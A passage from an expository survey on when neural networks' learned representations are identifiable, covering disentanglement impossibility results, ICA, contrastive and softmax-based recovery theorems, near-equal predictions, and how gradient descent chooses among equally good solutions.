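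Without labels, a practitioner could not have reliably identified the good runs, and measures such as reconstruction error were poor predictors of them. Settings chosen for their high score in one experiment did at least as well as randomly chosen settings 80.7% of the time when the dataset and metric stayed the same, but only 54.9% of the time when both changed. The extended version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the metrics do not always measure the same notion of disentanglement.

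The theorem rules out a general guarantee but does not predict these percentages. The experiment measured what six particular training objectives favoured with one architecture. Some runs scored well because the objectives have biases that the theorem does not account for.

### Networks trained on labels

Labels supply extra information, but they constrain only a network's output. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, splits a predictor into a representation f and a head k, so that its prediction for an input x is k(f(x)). Many pairs of f and k give the same predictions, and Sevetlidis calls the set of all such pairs a fiber. The predictor determines a property of the representation exactly when that property is the same for every pair in the fiber.

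In the colour-naming network, for example, the representation could be c alone, or the pair (c, p) with a head that ignores p. Both give the same predictions for every picture, and therefore the same loss under any loss function. But only the second representation changes when the square moves. We therefore cannot tell from the network's behaviour whether its representation is compact, or whether it contains position.

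Some properties of the representation hold however we factorise the predictor. If a network produces different outputs for two pictures, their representations must differ. More properties hold if we restrict which networks are permitted. For example, if the head never maps two different representations to the same output, the representation can depend on the square's position only if the output does too.

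Researchers can also read the activations of a colour-naming network and may find that it keeps track of position. This is evidence about that network, but not about others that behave the same way.

To see how much representations vary in practice, Sevetlidis trained image classifiers on Waterbirds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds against backgrounds of water or land. Sevetlidis used five training methods with ten runs each, all starting from the same pretrained network, and chose the settings for each method that came closest to ordinary training in validation accuracy and loss. Average test accuracy ranged only from 87.7% to 89.0%.

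The representations differed far more. Their effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions the activations use, averaged 35.7 under ordinary training and 1.9 when the network had a narrow bottleneck. A linear probe identified the background with 88.7% accuracy after ordinary training and 82.1% with the bottleneck; guessing would give 50%.

These networks performed similarly but did not compute the same function, so the experiment illustrates the criterion but does not test it. On the hardest combination of bird and background, the methods' average accuracy ranged from 54.5% to 63.1%. The most accurate method there also left the background among the easiest to read. Runs varied too much for this ranking to mean much, but it gives no reason to think that a network's predictions depend on the background just because the background is readable.

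### Language models with almost the same loss

A language model's test loss is an average over text from its training distribution, so text that is very rare in that distribution hardly affects it, and text that never occurs doesn't affect it at all. In a 2024 position paper, *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, Reizinger and colleagues worked out what the test loss therefore doesn't determine about a model.

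In one experiment, a small transformer was trained on strings such as aabb and aaabbb, which follow two rules: the numbers of a's and b's are equal, and no a comes after a b. It was then given prompts that already broke the ordering rule, such as abaa. These prompts never occur in the training distribution, so the training loss does not depend on how the model continues them. The model could still follow the other rule, for example by adding bb to abaa. After ordinary training, it balanced the letters in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 seeds, whereas an untrained network never did.

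Two other versions received additional training on how to continue such prompts, with either unbalanced or balanced examples.

| Training | Validation loss | Prompts completed with equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
| With unbalanced examples | 0.0223 | 0% |
| With balanced examples | 0.0199 | 83% |

The losses are not exactly equal, but the small differences between them give little hint of such a large difference in behaviour.

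In-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, raises a similar problem for prompts that are possible but rare. Reizinger and colleagues start from an idealised model that provably learns in context. They change it only for prompts with exactly n examples, making the second most likely answer slightly more probable than the correct one, so the altered model gets these prompts wrong. But the probability that a training document has this layout shrinks exponentially as n grows, and the difference in loss between the two models shrinks with it. If each further example at least halves that probability, 20 examples bring the difference below one millionth.

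The altered model is a weak example of a model that lacks in-context learning, since it could still learn from prompts with a different number of examples. Still, the proof shows that a nearly perfect loss doesn't guarantee in-context learning on any particular kind of long prompt.

Models can agree on every input and still respond differently to fine-tuning, which means further training on new data. A model that predicts abx computes the same function with a = b = 1 as with a = 10 and b = 0.1. But one small gradient step changes the product ab in proportion to a² + b², so the change is about 50 times as large with the unequal weights. Reizinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Liu and colleagues that found a similar effect in transformers. A large transformer can contain an exact copy of a small one, but training the large model led to a different solution. The two models had the same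 pretraining loss, but their accuracy after fine-tuning differed by 10%.

### Whether the counterexamples are contrived

A drawing program that stores two mixtures of position and colour and separates them again for every picture would be odd. A language model that fails only when the prompt contains exactly 20 examples would be even odder. If real generators and trained networks never look like this, the impossibility results might seem to have little practical importance.

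Gresele and colleagues turn this suspicion into a mathematical condition. The general rotation formula contains F, so the alternative generator depends on the exact distribution of its own latent variables. They compare this with a recording of several people talking at once, where we would not expect the speakers' positions to be adjusted to one another or to the microphones. Their condition requires, roughly, that small changes in different latent variables move the observation in perpendicular directions, and it excludes a large class of the known counterexamples. Ghosh and colleagues caution that this does not prove there are no others.

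The condition also cannot come from the data. Both drawing programs fit the pictures perfectly, so rejecting the rotated one requires a further standard, such as simplicity or the ability to change one variable at a time. That standard may well be right. Locatello and colleagues accept that real generators may have structure that a learner could exploit, and say that their theorem doesn't make disentanglement impossible in practice. But the theorem does mean that disentanglement succeeds only if training favours particular solutions and the true generator is of the kind it favours.

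Even if a mixed solution exists, training may be unlikely to find it. Reizinger and colleagues compare the biases of a training procedure to a prior distribution over equally good models, some of which are much easier to reach than others. Their experiment with a's and b's shows such a bias: the model balanced the letters after an impossible prompt in 43.7% of cases, although the ordinary loss did not reward it for doing so. Changing the architecture, the optimiser or the starting weights could change that figure without changing the loss.

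## Conditions under which training recovers the latent variables

A theorem that guarantees recovery must change at least one condition of the impossibility result, and that change is an assumption about how the data arose.

### Linear mixtures

Independent component analysis (ICA) works because linear mixtures are identifiable if at most one latent variable is Gaussian. Suppose the latent variables p and c are independent and uniform with variance 1, and each observation consists of two weighted sums of them. ICA first whitens the data, transforming them linearly so that the two coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. The whitened data then differ from p and c only by a rotation or reflection.

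To find the rotation, ICA can look for the directions in which the data are least Gaussian. One measure is excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a Gaussian variable and −1.2 for a uniform one. The mixture p cos θ + c sin θ has excess kurtosis

−1.2 (cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ),

which is −1.2 for p or c alone and −0.6 for an equal mixture. Mixing independent variables brings them closer to a Gaussian, as the central limit theorem would suggest, so the least Gaussian directions are the original ones. If p and c were both Gaussian, every direction would give 0 and the search would have nothing to find.

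*Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (Mikulasch and Zenke, 2026) describes a version based on likelihood, which assumes a distribution P for the latent variables and chooses the unmixing matrix W that maximises the average of log P(Wx) + log |det W|. The first term favours outputs that fit P, and the second stops W from shrinking all the data to a point. P only has to resemble the true distribution roughly, for example by also being flatter or more sharply peaked than a Gaussian. But if a nonlinear function replaces W, matching P is no longer enough to recover the latent variables, because the percentile recipe in the previous section produces mixtures of them with exactly the right distribution.

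### Auxiliary variables

Extra information can rule out these mixtures. Suppose the drawing program runs on two days, and p and c are always independent and Gaussian. On Monday both have variance 1, but on Tuesday the variance of p is 4. The rotated variables u = (p − c)/√2 and v = (p + c)/√2 are independent on Monday, but on Tuesday their covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so they are dependent. A learner who knows the day and looks for variables that are independent on both days can therefore reject the rotation. This works because the variances of p and c changed by different factors. If both had risen to 4, u and v would have been independent on both days.

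The day is an example of an auxiliary variable, which is observed alongside the data and affects the distribution of the latent variables. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) describes the general method, in which a network learns to tell real pairs of an observation and its auxiliary value from pairs with the wrong value. If the latent variables are independent given the auxiliary value, and that value affects them in enough different ways, the best possible network recovers each latent variable up to its own invertible function. In time-contrastive learning, the auxiliary variable is time. For the simplest distributions, this method recovers the latent variables only up to a linear map. In 2020, Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues extended the theory to variational autoencoders, the kind of model that Locatello and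 colleagues had tested without auxiliary information.

### Pairs and sequences

Contrastive learning gets its extra information from pairs. SimCLR, a contrastive method for images, makes two altered copies of each picture, for example by cropping it. The network learns to give similar representations to the two copies and dissimilar ones to different pictures.

In 2021 Zimmermann and colleagues proved that this kind of training can recover the latent variables up to rotation and reflection. They assumed that the generator is invertible and that the latent vectors are spread evenly over a sphere. They also assumed that if a picture has latent vector z, the latent vector z′ of its altered copy has probability density proportional to exp(κ z·z′), where z·z′ is the inner product and κ controls how close the two vectors usually are. This is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, the spherical counterpart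 of an isotropic Gaussian. At the optimum, the network's similarity scores match these probabilities. If the scores use the same scale κ, the representation h satisfies h(z)·h(z′) = z·z′ for every pair. Because h preserves all inner products, it is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

The proof requires alterations to be equally likely in every direction of the latent space. Cropping a photograph can violate this condition, because it can move an object a long way without changing its colour. Reizinger and colleagues point out in their 2025 position paper that SimCLR-style methods depend on large crops. A later theorem allows alterations of different strengths. Nelson and colleagues add that checking the original condition requires access to the true latent variables.

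Mikulasch and Zenke study sequence models that predict their own next representation from earlier ones. They assume that each latent state is a possibly complicated function of the past plus Gaussian noise whose spread never changes. If the encoder is invertible on the data and the predictions cover the whole latent space, the optimal representation matches the latent variables up to a linear map and a shift. A nonlinear map would stretch or bend the noise more in some places than in others, so the prediction errors would no longer have the same Gaussian shape everywhere.

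To test this, Mikulasch and Zenke simulated a dot moving around a plane and distorted its path with a swirl before drawing it. After training, a linear map from the representation recovered the dot's true position with an R² of 0.94. A heuristic training method, similar to those used to train some large video models, recovered the position only approximately.

### Why equal predictions force a linear match

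All these results start from a description of how the data arose. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, did without one and studied only the conditions under which two trained models must agree.

Their theorem covers models that end in a softmax, which includes most classifiers and language models. Let f(x) be the representation just before the output, a vector with M entries. Each possible output y, such as a word or a class label, has its own vector g(y). The model assigns y the probability

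p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y′. The sum is the same for every output, so it cancels when we divide the probabilities of two outputs a and b. Taking logarithms gives

log p(a|x) − log p(b|x) = f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)).

Now suppose a second model, with functions f* and g*, gives the same probabilities for every input. The left-hand side is then the same for both models, so

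f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)) = f*(x)·(g*(a) − g*(b)).

Each pair of outputs gives one such equation. Take M pairs, and let L and L* be the matrices whose columns are the difference vectors of the two models. Together the equations become

Lᵀf(x) = L*ᵀf*(x).

If the M difference vectors in each model are linearly independent, both matrices are invertible, and

f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L*ᵀf*(x).

The matrix in front of f*(x) doesn't depend on x, so a single invertible linear map connects the two representations.

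For example, suppose two models with two-dimensional representations assign the same probabilities to the outputs red, green and blue for every picture. The vectors for these outputs are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the first model, and (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) in the second. If green is e² times as probable as red for some picture, and blue is e⁴ times as probable as red, the first model's representation of the picture must be (2, 4) and the second's must be (0, 2). In general, if the first model's representation of a picture is (s, t), the second's is (s − t/2, t/2).

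Roeder and colleagues call the requirement of linearly independent differences the diversity condition. For an M-dimensional representation, it requires at least M + 1 possible outputs. A classifier with ten classes and a 512-dimensional representation fails it. GPT-2, an early large language model, has enough outputs, with about 50,000 tokens and a representation of at most a few thousand dimensions.

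The diversity condition also excludes the colour-naming network that stores position but ignores it when choosing an output. The differences between its output vectors would not involve position, so they could not span the representation space. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to such networks, and it doesn't show that networks avoid storing unused information.

Roeder and colleagues first tested the theorem on an artificial task with 18 classes and two-dimensional representations, which met all its conditions. The representations of two networks with different random starting weights became almost perfectly linearly related after about 4,000 training steps. They then trained networks to match the top of a photograph to its bottom. Pairs of these networks became more alike with longer training, more data and larger hidden layers. Across four sizes of GPT-2, the final hidden layers were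 more linearly related than three earlier layers, which the theorem does not cover.

None of this shows that the representations match the world. The proof contains no latent variables and no data-generating process, so it would also hold for two models that had learned the same wrong probabilities. In the terms of the first section, it establishes statistical but not structural identifiability.

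### Classification as recovery

Reizinger and colleagues obtain structural identifiability by adding assumptions about the data. Each class c has a centre v_c on a sphere of latent vectors, and its pictures have latent vectors z scattered around that centre with density proportional to exp(κ v_c·z). A continuous generator maps each z to a picture x, and different latent vectors always produce different pictures. There must also be enough classes, with centres spread out in every direction of the latent space.

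If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the true probability of class c for a picture x with latent vector z:

P(c|x) = exp(κ v_c·z) / Σ exp(κ v_c′·z).

This is a softmax model whose representation is z itself and whose output vectors are κv_c. A classifier that reaches the minimum of the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classification, gives exactly these probabilities. The data-generating process can therefore replace the second model in Roeder and colleagues' derivation, so the classifier's representation must be a linear function of the true latent vector.

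The assumption about class centres requires every latent direction to affect which class is likely. If the labels name only the square's colour, the centres carry no information about position, and the theorem doesn't apply. The other assumptions are also restrictive. For example, Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that an object's orientation in three dimensions doesn't have the geometry of a sphere.

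Researchers tested the theorem by generating data from known latent vectors, training a classifier on the data, and fitting a linear map from the classifier's representation back to those vectors.

| Latent dimensions | Classes | Scatter within a class | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | As assumed, κ = 10 | 99.8% |
| 10 | 100 | As assumed, κ = 10 | 97.2% |
| 20 | 100 | As assumed, κ = 10 | 82.1% |
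| 5 | 10 | As assumed, κ = 10 | 97.5% |
| 5 | 100 | As assumed but much tighter, κ = 50 | 65.5% |
| 5 | 100 | Gaussian instead | 99.6% |
| 5 | 100 | Laplace instead | 85.4% |

The score is lowest when the data have the assumed distribution, and it hardly drops with Gaussian scatter, which violates the assumptions. So the theorem's conditions are a poor guide to how well a finite amount of training will work.

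Reizinger and colleagues also trained networks to classify objects in standard datasets of synthetic and photographed scenes. Linear readouts could then recover other properties. In one dataset, the correlation between predicted and true object size rose from 0.21 for raw pixels to 0.99 for a convolutional network. In another, the correlation for horizontal position rose from 0.28 to 0.90. The theorem doesn't explain these results well. In dSprites, one of the datasets, every shape appears at every position, so position doesn't help predict shape. Yet a linear readout recovered position with a correlation of 0.99, up from 0.92 for raw pixels. Something other than the labels, perhaps the architecture or the way the network learns, must have kept the information.

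For real photographs, Reizinger and colleagues used ImageNet-X, in which people have marked properties such as unusual brightness or pose. Linear classifiers could decode most of these properties from standard image classifiers at better than chance. They could also decode some, including brightness, from raw pixels or an untrained network. The researchers say that the marked properties are probably not the true latent variables.

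### Concepts behind the next token

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, apply a similar argument to language models. They suppose that discrete latent concepts, such as a text's language or topic, generate both the context x and the next token y. The concepts may influence one another in any way, but once we know all of them, the context gives no further information about the next token. Let c₁, c₂ and so on be the possible combinations of concept values. Under the conditions below, a model that predicts the next token perfectly has a final representation

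f(x) ≈ A [log P(c₁|x), log P(c₂|x), …] + b,

where the matrix A and the vector b are the same for every context. The representation thus reflects how probable each combination of concepts is given the text so far. This resembles the belief states of the second section, except that it uses logarithms of the probabilities.

The formula offers an explanation for a familiar observation. If two contexts differ only in whether the text is English or French, their representations should differ along roughly the same direction, whatever the text is about. Adding the English-to-French direction to a representation should then make the model behave as if French were more likely.

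The result requires Roeder and colleagues' diversity condition and three others. The context and next token together must almost determine the concepts. Replacing one of the tokens in the diversity condition with another must barely change the probabilities of the concepts given the token alone. The same replacement must also not change the log-probabilities of the concepts by much given both the token and its context. Liu and colleagues regard these conditions as mild. But by Bayes' rule, if those tokens carry almost the same information about the concepts, the concepts have little influence on which of those tokens comes next, which fits awkwardly with the idea that a model learns the concepts by predicting tokens.

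The linear match is also weaker than it sounds. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have 1,048,576 combinations, but a representation usually has only a few thousand dimensions. The matrix A must then discard most of the list, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that any particular concept can be recovered from what remains.

In simulations with randomly generated networks of concepts, linear classifiers recovered the concepts more accurately when there were more observed variables to infer them from. To test real models, Liu and colleagues used word pairs that differ in one of 27 binary concepts, such as gender. For each concept, they computed a direction from the differences between paired representations and separately trained a linear classifier. In the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 families, each classifier aligned with its own concept's direction and much less with the others. This agrees with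 the theory but is weak evidence, since a classifier trained to separate the pairs would tend to align with the difference between them anyway. Sparse autoencoders, which were trained without labels, did less well. In three Pythia models, the average correlation between a concept and its best-matching feature stayed below 0.8 for all four types of autoencoder tested.

### When the predictions are only nearly equal

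Roeder and colleagues' derivation needs exactly equal probabilities, and two real training runs never give those. We might hope that nearly equal predictions would give nearly equal representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that this can fail under the usual measure of closeness, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two models p and p* and a given input, it is

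Σ p(y|x) log [p(y|x) / p*(y|x)].

The factor p(y|x) gives unlikely outputs almost no weight. Suppose two models are both nearly certain that a picture shows a truck. One gives "ship" a probability of 10⁻⁶ and "horse" 10⁻⁹, and the other swaps the two values. The swap adds only about 0.000007 to the divergence. But the derivation uses differences of log-probabilities, and the difference between ship and horse is 6.9 in one model and −6.9 in the other.

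Nielsen and colleagues construct such models, starting with one in which each input's representation points most closely towards the output vector of its predicted label. They make a second by swapping the labels' positions, moving each cluster of inputs with its output vector. Both models predict the same label for every input, but they differ in which labels are neighbours. Lengthening all the output vectors pushes the predicted label's probability towards 1, so this difference matters less. In one simulation, lengthening the vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence between the models from 0.89 to 0.0001. The representations stayed fixed, and their average correlation across the two models, after the best linear alignment, never rose above 0.001.

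So if every training input has only one correct label, two models can come arbitrarily close to the minimum loss with representations that are not even roughly linearly related. This may also help explain the 65.5% in the table above, since the classifier is nearly certain of most labels when classes are tight.

Nielsen and colleagues found a similar exchange, which they had not built in, when they trained image classifiers with two-dimensional representations on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one run, the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another they lay between the cars and the horses. The two runs had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but their representations had an average correlation of only 0.55 after alignment. This shows that models with similar performance can have different representations. It is not an example of the theorem's more extreme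 case, in which the predictions are nearly identical, because the KL divergence between the two models' predictions was about 1.1.

Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance between models, based on how much their log-probabilities vary relative to one another. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the models' representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. Their dissimilarity measure runs from 0 to 1 for models of this kind, so with 768 dimensions the guarantee is informative only when ε is below about 0.00065. The CIFAR-10 models were not close enough for it to apply. In experiments on synthetic data, wider networks were closer by this distance and had more similar representations. Training may therefore avoid the worst cases, but the theorems do not explain why.

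### Earlier layers

Interpretability researchers often study layers well before the output, where Roeder and colleagues' theorem gives no guarantee. Nelson and colleagues extend the theory to these layers by limiting how much the rest of the network can distort distances.

Split a network into an encoder f, which computes the representation, and the remaining layers g. Suppose two training runs give identical outputs, and that g preserves distances exactly in both. The distance between any two inputs' representations then equals the distance between their outputs, so it is the same in both runs. Two sets of points with the same distances can differ only by a rigid map. Nelson and colleagues prove an approximate version. If g stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, the representations agree up to a rigid map with tolerance

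ε = C√(2L + L²),

where C does not depend on L. The square root makes this guarantee weaken quickly. Distortion of 1% gives ε = 0.14C, and distortion of 10% gives 0.46C. A network whose later layers discard information shrinks some distances to zero, so the theorem excludes it.

They tested the prediction on pairs of autoencoders trained on images of handwritten digits. Each decoder, the part that reconstructs the image, had three layers that preserved distances except at their activation functions, which multiplied negative values by an adjustable number α between 0 and 1. The decoder could therefore distort distances by a factor of at most 1/α³, which is 8 when α = 0.5. As predicted, pairs whose decoders distorted distances less had more similar representations after the two were rigidly aligned as closely as possible.

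In a second theorem, Nelson and colleagues show that applying ordinary linear ICA to the activations can reduce the remaining rotational ambiguity to signed permutations, with a somewhat larger error. In practice, ICA closed only part of the gap between the best permutation of units and the best rigid map. It closed nearly 60% of the gap for masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image, and 25% for two copies of Pythia-160M.

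Nelson and colleagues move from agreement between runs to recovery of the latent variables by assuming that the generator also nearly preserves distances. For example, when a square in an image shifts slightly to the right, a thin strip of pixels lights up on one side and another goes dark on the other, and the strips have the same area wherever the square started. If the latent variables are also independent and non-Gaussian, an autoencoder with perfect reconstruction and low distortion nearly recovers them up to a rigid map, and ICA then separates them. The impossibility result does not apply here because the percentile recipe usually stretches some regions of the latent space more than others, which violates the distance assumption.

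On four sets of rendered or photographed scenes with known factors, plain autoencoders followed by ICA scored 0.65 out of 1 for how far each coordinate encoded only one factor, compared with 0.39 without ICA and 0.59 for the best specialised method. On a less important measure, whether each factor appeared in only one coordinate, a specialised method scored 0.59 and the autoencoders with ICA scored 0.40. Nelson and colleagues used the true factors to choose each method's settings, so these scores are the best the methods can achieve. Locatello and colleagues found that choosing good settings without labels is a large part of the problem.

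The final experiment used OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder trained on microscope images of cells. Biologists want to know whether switching off a gene changes a cell's appearance, but images also differ for technical reasons, such as which laboratory plate the cells were on. Nelson and colleagues trained classifiers to tell altered cells from normal ones and tested them on plates not used in training. The scores below give the probability that a classifier ranks a random altered sample above a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5.

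| Gene | Original activations | Whitened | Whitened, then ICA | Whitened, then a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIF3H | 0.682 | 0.724 | 0.749 | 0.725 |
| MTOR | 0.663 | 0.690 | 0.705 | 0.679 |
| PLK1 | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.815 | 0.792 |

ICA gave the best score for every gene tested. The classifiers were decision trees, which split the data on one coordinate at a time, so they benefit when useful information is concentrated in a few coordinates. Its higher scores suggest that ICA separated some biological variation from technical variation. But nobody knows the true latent variables of these cells, so the experiment can't show that the coordinates match them.

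### From theorems to trained networks

Real training stops short of the global minimum that nearly all these theorems assume, and Nielsen and colleagues' construction shows why even a tiny remaining gap can matter. Reizinger and colleagues note that there are very few theoretical results for finite datasets and none on the effect of batch size, although both make a difference in practice. The theory also doesn't account for the starting weights or the course of training.

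More fundamentally, researchers often can't check the assumptions. They can count a language model's output tokens, but they can't observe whether the latent variables of photographs lie on a sphere or whether a few concepts generate both a context and its next token. Even the distortion in Nelson and colleagues' theorem, which is a property of the network itself, is hard to measure, so Nelson and colleagues tested its consequences instead. Such tests can provide evidence against the assumptions but can't establish them, because a network might represent a variable linearly for reasons unrelated to the theorem.

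Reizinger and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They write that identifiability guarantees are valuable only if they describe what happens in practice or help to develop theories that do. They propose extending the theory to cover training dynamics, finite and varied data, and the biases from architecture, starting weights and optimisers. They call this extension Singular Identifiability Theory, after singular learning theory, which adapted statistical learning theory to neural networks. Theorists would base their models of the data on observation rather than mathematical convenience, and test them on large rendered datasets with known latent variables.

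The position paper also argues against relying on larger models and more data instead of theory. A bigger dataset can improve performance on inputs that used to be unfamiliar simply because it contains more of them, so the improvement doesn't show that the network has found the underlying structure. This is a good reason to want a better theory, but Singular Identifiability Theory is so far a list of research questions without theorems. Its questions about training dynamics matter most for premise 3, because a theorem about the global minimum cannot explain which of many nearly optimal networks gradient descent will reach.

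## How gradient-based training chooses among equally good solutions

For very small models, we can calculate exactly where gradient descent will end. That endpoint depends on the starting weights and the step size, and changing either can change what a network represents without changing its final loss.

### One layer of weights

Suppose a model predicts y as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has inputs (1, 2) and the answer 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit it perfectly, such as (1, 2), (5, 0) or (−5, 5). The gradient of the squared error is always a multiple of the inputs, so every step moves the weights along the direction (1, 2). If the weights start at (0, 0), gradient descent can therefore reach only one perfect fit, (1, 2). This is also the perfect fit closest to zero, called the minimum-norm solution, because the path meets the line of solutions at a right angle.

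The same argument works for any linear regression that has more weights than examples. Each step is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so gradient descent ends at the perfect fit nearest to its starting point if the steps are small enough for it to converge. For instance, if it starts at (3, −1), it ends at (3.8, 0.6).

Nothing in this procedure favours the rule that produced the data. If the true rule was y = 5x₁, the correct answer for a new case with inputs (1, 0) is 5, but the minimum-norm solution predicts 1. The prediction also depends on the units. If we record x₁ in units a tenth as large, the training inputs become (10, 2), and the minimum-norm solution predicts about 4.8 for the same new case.

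In classification, the loss may have no minimum. For example, a linear classifier whose boundary must pass through the origin can separate a positive example at (3, 0) from a negative one at (−1, −1). Once the weights classify both correctly, doubling them lowers the logistic loss further, so the weights grow without limit and only their direction can converge. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that if a linear boundary can separate the classes, this direction tends towards that of the maximum-margin boundary, which lies as far as possible from the nearest training example.

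In the example, the first step from zero points along (4, 1). But a training example's influence on the gradient shrinks exponentially as the model becomes more confident about it. When the weights have length 10 and point along (1, 1), the positive example's factor in the gradient is about 1,200 times smaller than the negative one's. Nearly all further growth is then along (1, 1), the maximum-margin direction. The weights turn toward it slowly because their length grows only with the logarithm of the training time. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) cites later work that extends the result to some nonlinear networks.

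### Two weights in a row

Now consider a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output, and no activation function. The hidden unit computes w₁x and the output is w₂w₁x. If the data follow y = 2x, any weights with w₁w₂ = 2 are perfect. Take the loss to be ½(w₁w₂ − 2)². Under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small, the weights change at the rates

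dw₁/dt = −(w₁w₂ − 2)w₂ and dw₂/dt = −(w₁w₂ − 2)w₁.

Multiplying the first equation by 2w₁ and the second by 2w₂ makes their right-hand sides equal. So w₁² and w₂² change by equal amounts, and w₁² − w₂² keeps its initial value throughout training. This value and the condition w₁w₂ = 2 together determine where training ends.

| Start (w₁, w₂) | Step size | End (w₁, w₂) | Hidden activation for x = 1 |
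|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | Infinitely small | (1.42, 1.41) | 1.42 |
| (3, 0) | Infinitely small | (3.07, 0.65) | 3.07 |
| (3, 0) | 0.25 | (1.83, 1.10) | 1.83 |

All three networks compute 2x, but their hidden units respond differently.

The last row shows the effect of larger steps. With learning rate η, each step multiplies w₁² − w₂² by 1 − η²(w₁w₂ − 2)², so the difference is no longer constant. Large steps also rule out some solutions. At a perfect solution of this network, the greatest curvature of the loss, called its sharpness, is w₁² + w₂². Gradient descent is unstable wherever the sharpness exceeds 2/η, which is 8 when η = 0.25. The solution (3.07, 0.65) has a sharpness of 9.8, so training cannot settle there, and it overshoots to a solution with a sharpness of 4.5.

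Simon and colleagues describe similar conserved quantities in larger networks. For each hidden unit in a ReLU network, the squared size of the incoming weights minus that of the outgoing weights stays constant under gradient flow. This follows from the rescaling described in the first section. Stochastic gradient descent, which uses a small batch of examples for each step, breaks this conservation only weakly.

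### Rich and lazy training

When training started at (0.1, 0), the hidden unit's weight grew fourteenfold. When it started at (3, 0), with infinitely small steps, that weight grew by about 2%, and nearly all the change was in the second weight. Theorists call training "rich" when the hidden features change substantially to suit the task, and "lazy" when they barely move.

In a network with one hidden unit, the features can differ only in scale. In a wider network they can also differ in direction, as an experiment by Chizat and colleagues, later reproduced by Simon and colleagues, shows. They trained a ReLU network with 200 hidden units to imitate a "teacher" network with three, and multiplied the trained network's output by a constant. When the constant was 0.1, the hidden units' weights grew and clustered around the directions of the teacher's three units. When it was 30, the weights hardly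 moved, although the loss still fell. A large constant turns tiny changes in the weights into large changes in the output, so the network can fit the data without learning new features.

Width has a similar effect. With the standard scaling of the starting weights, a network becomes lazy as its width goes to infinity. Training then amounts to linear regression on features fixed by the random starting weights, so with squared error it leads to the solution nearest those weights, as in the one-layer example. If the final layer is scaled by one over the width, instead of one over its square root, features can change even in the infinite limit.

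These results describe mathematical limits, and real networks lie somewhere between them. Lazy models often need more data than real networks do, which suggests that real training is at least partly rich. Whether training is lazy or rich affects how to interpret a probe's success. A probe might read an object's position from a lazy network only because random features preserve information about the input, in which case its success would not be evidence of anything learned in training.

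### Learning one pattern at a time

Suppose that both weights of the two-weight network start at the same small value. Let a be their product and s the product that fits the data. Then

da/dt = 2a(s − a).

Growth is slow at first because a is small, then speeds up, and levels off as a approaches s. If a starts at 0.001, it reaches s/2 after 1.04 units of time when s = 4 and after 3.45 when s = 1.

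In 2014 Saxe and colleagues showed that deep linear networks can learn in the same way. If the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, and the starting weights are small and suitably aligned with the task, training under gradient flow follows a separate equation for each mode. A mode pairs a combination of inputs with the combination of outputs it predicts. The network learns the strongest modes first.

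For instance, a two-layer linear network might have to output 4p and c, given the coloured square's position p and colour c. If both modes start at 0.001, then after two units of time the network has learned 99.9% of the effect of position but only 5% of the effect of colour. Anyone who examined the hidden layer then would find position and almost no trace of colour.

Modes need not match latent variables. If the outputs were 4(p + c)/√2 and (p − c)/√2, the modes would be p + c and p − c, and the network would learn p + c first. The order depends on correlations between inputs and outputs, and would be the same whether or not p could be changed without changing c.

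Simon and colleagues report that smaller starting weights, greater depth, noisier batches and an explicit penalty on large weights all strengthen this preference for a few strong modes. Nonlinear networks also often learn simpler functions before more complex ones, but this is mainly an empirical observation. The next section discusses whether a preference for simplicity could lead a network to the latent variables.

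### Four classes of solution

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe describe every set of weights that minimises the squared error of a two-layer linear network, regardless of how training reaches it. They assume that the hidden layer is wide enough not to restrict the function. Besides the general solutions, they identify three classes that also minimise another quantity. In the table, "size" means the sum of squared entries, W₁ and W₂ are the weights of the two layers, and the similarity matrix contains the inner product of the hidden vectors for every pair of inputs.

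| Class | Further quantity it minimises | Similarity matrix of the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | None | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | Size of the overall map W₂W₁ | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm | Size of the hidden activations plus size of W₂ | Unique, set by the targets |
| Minimum weight-norm | Size of W₁ plus size of W₂ | Unique, set by the inputs and targets |

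Braun and colleagues call a representation task-specific if the training data determine its similarity matrix, and task-agnostic if the matrix depends on the choice of weights. They illustrate the difference with a network that learns where items belong in a hierarchy. Among the general solutions, they could choose weights that made the items' hidden vectors trace the outline of an elephant. In the minimum representation-norm solution, items closer together in the hierarchy had more similar hidden vectors.

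Task-specific representations are still not completely unique, because rotating or reflecting the hidden layer leaves its similarity matrix unchanged.

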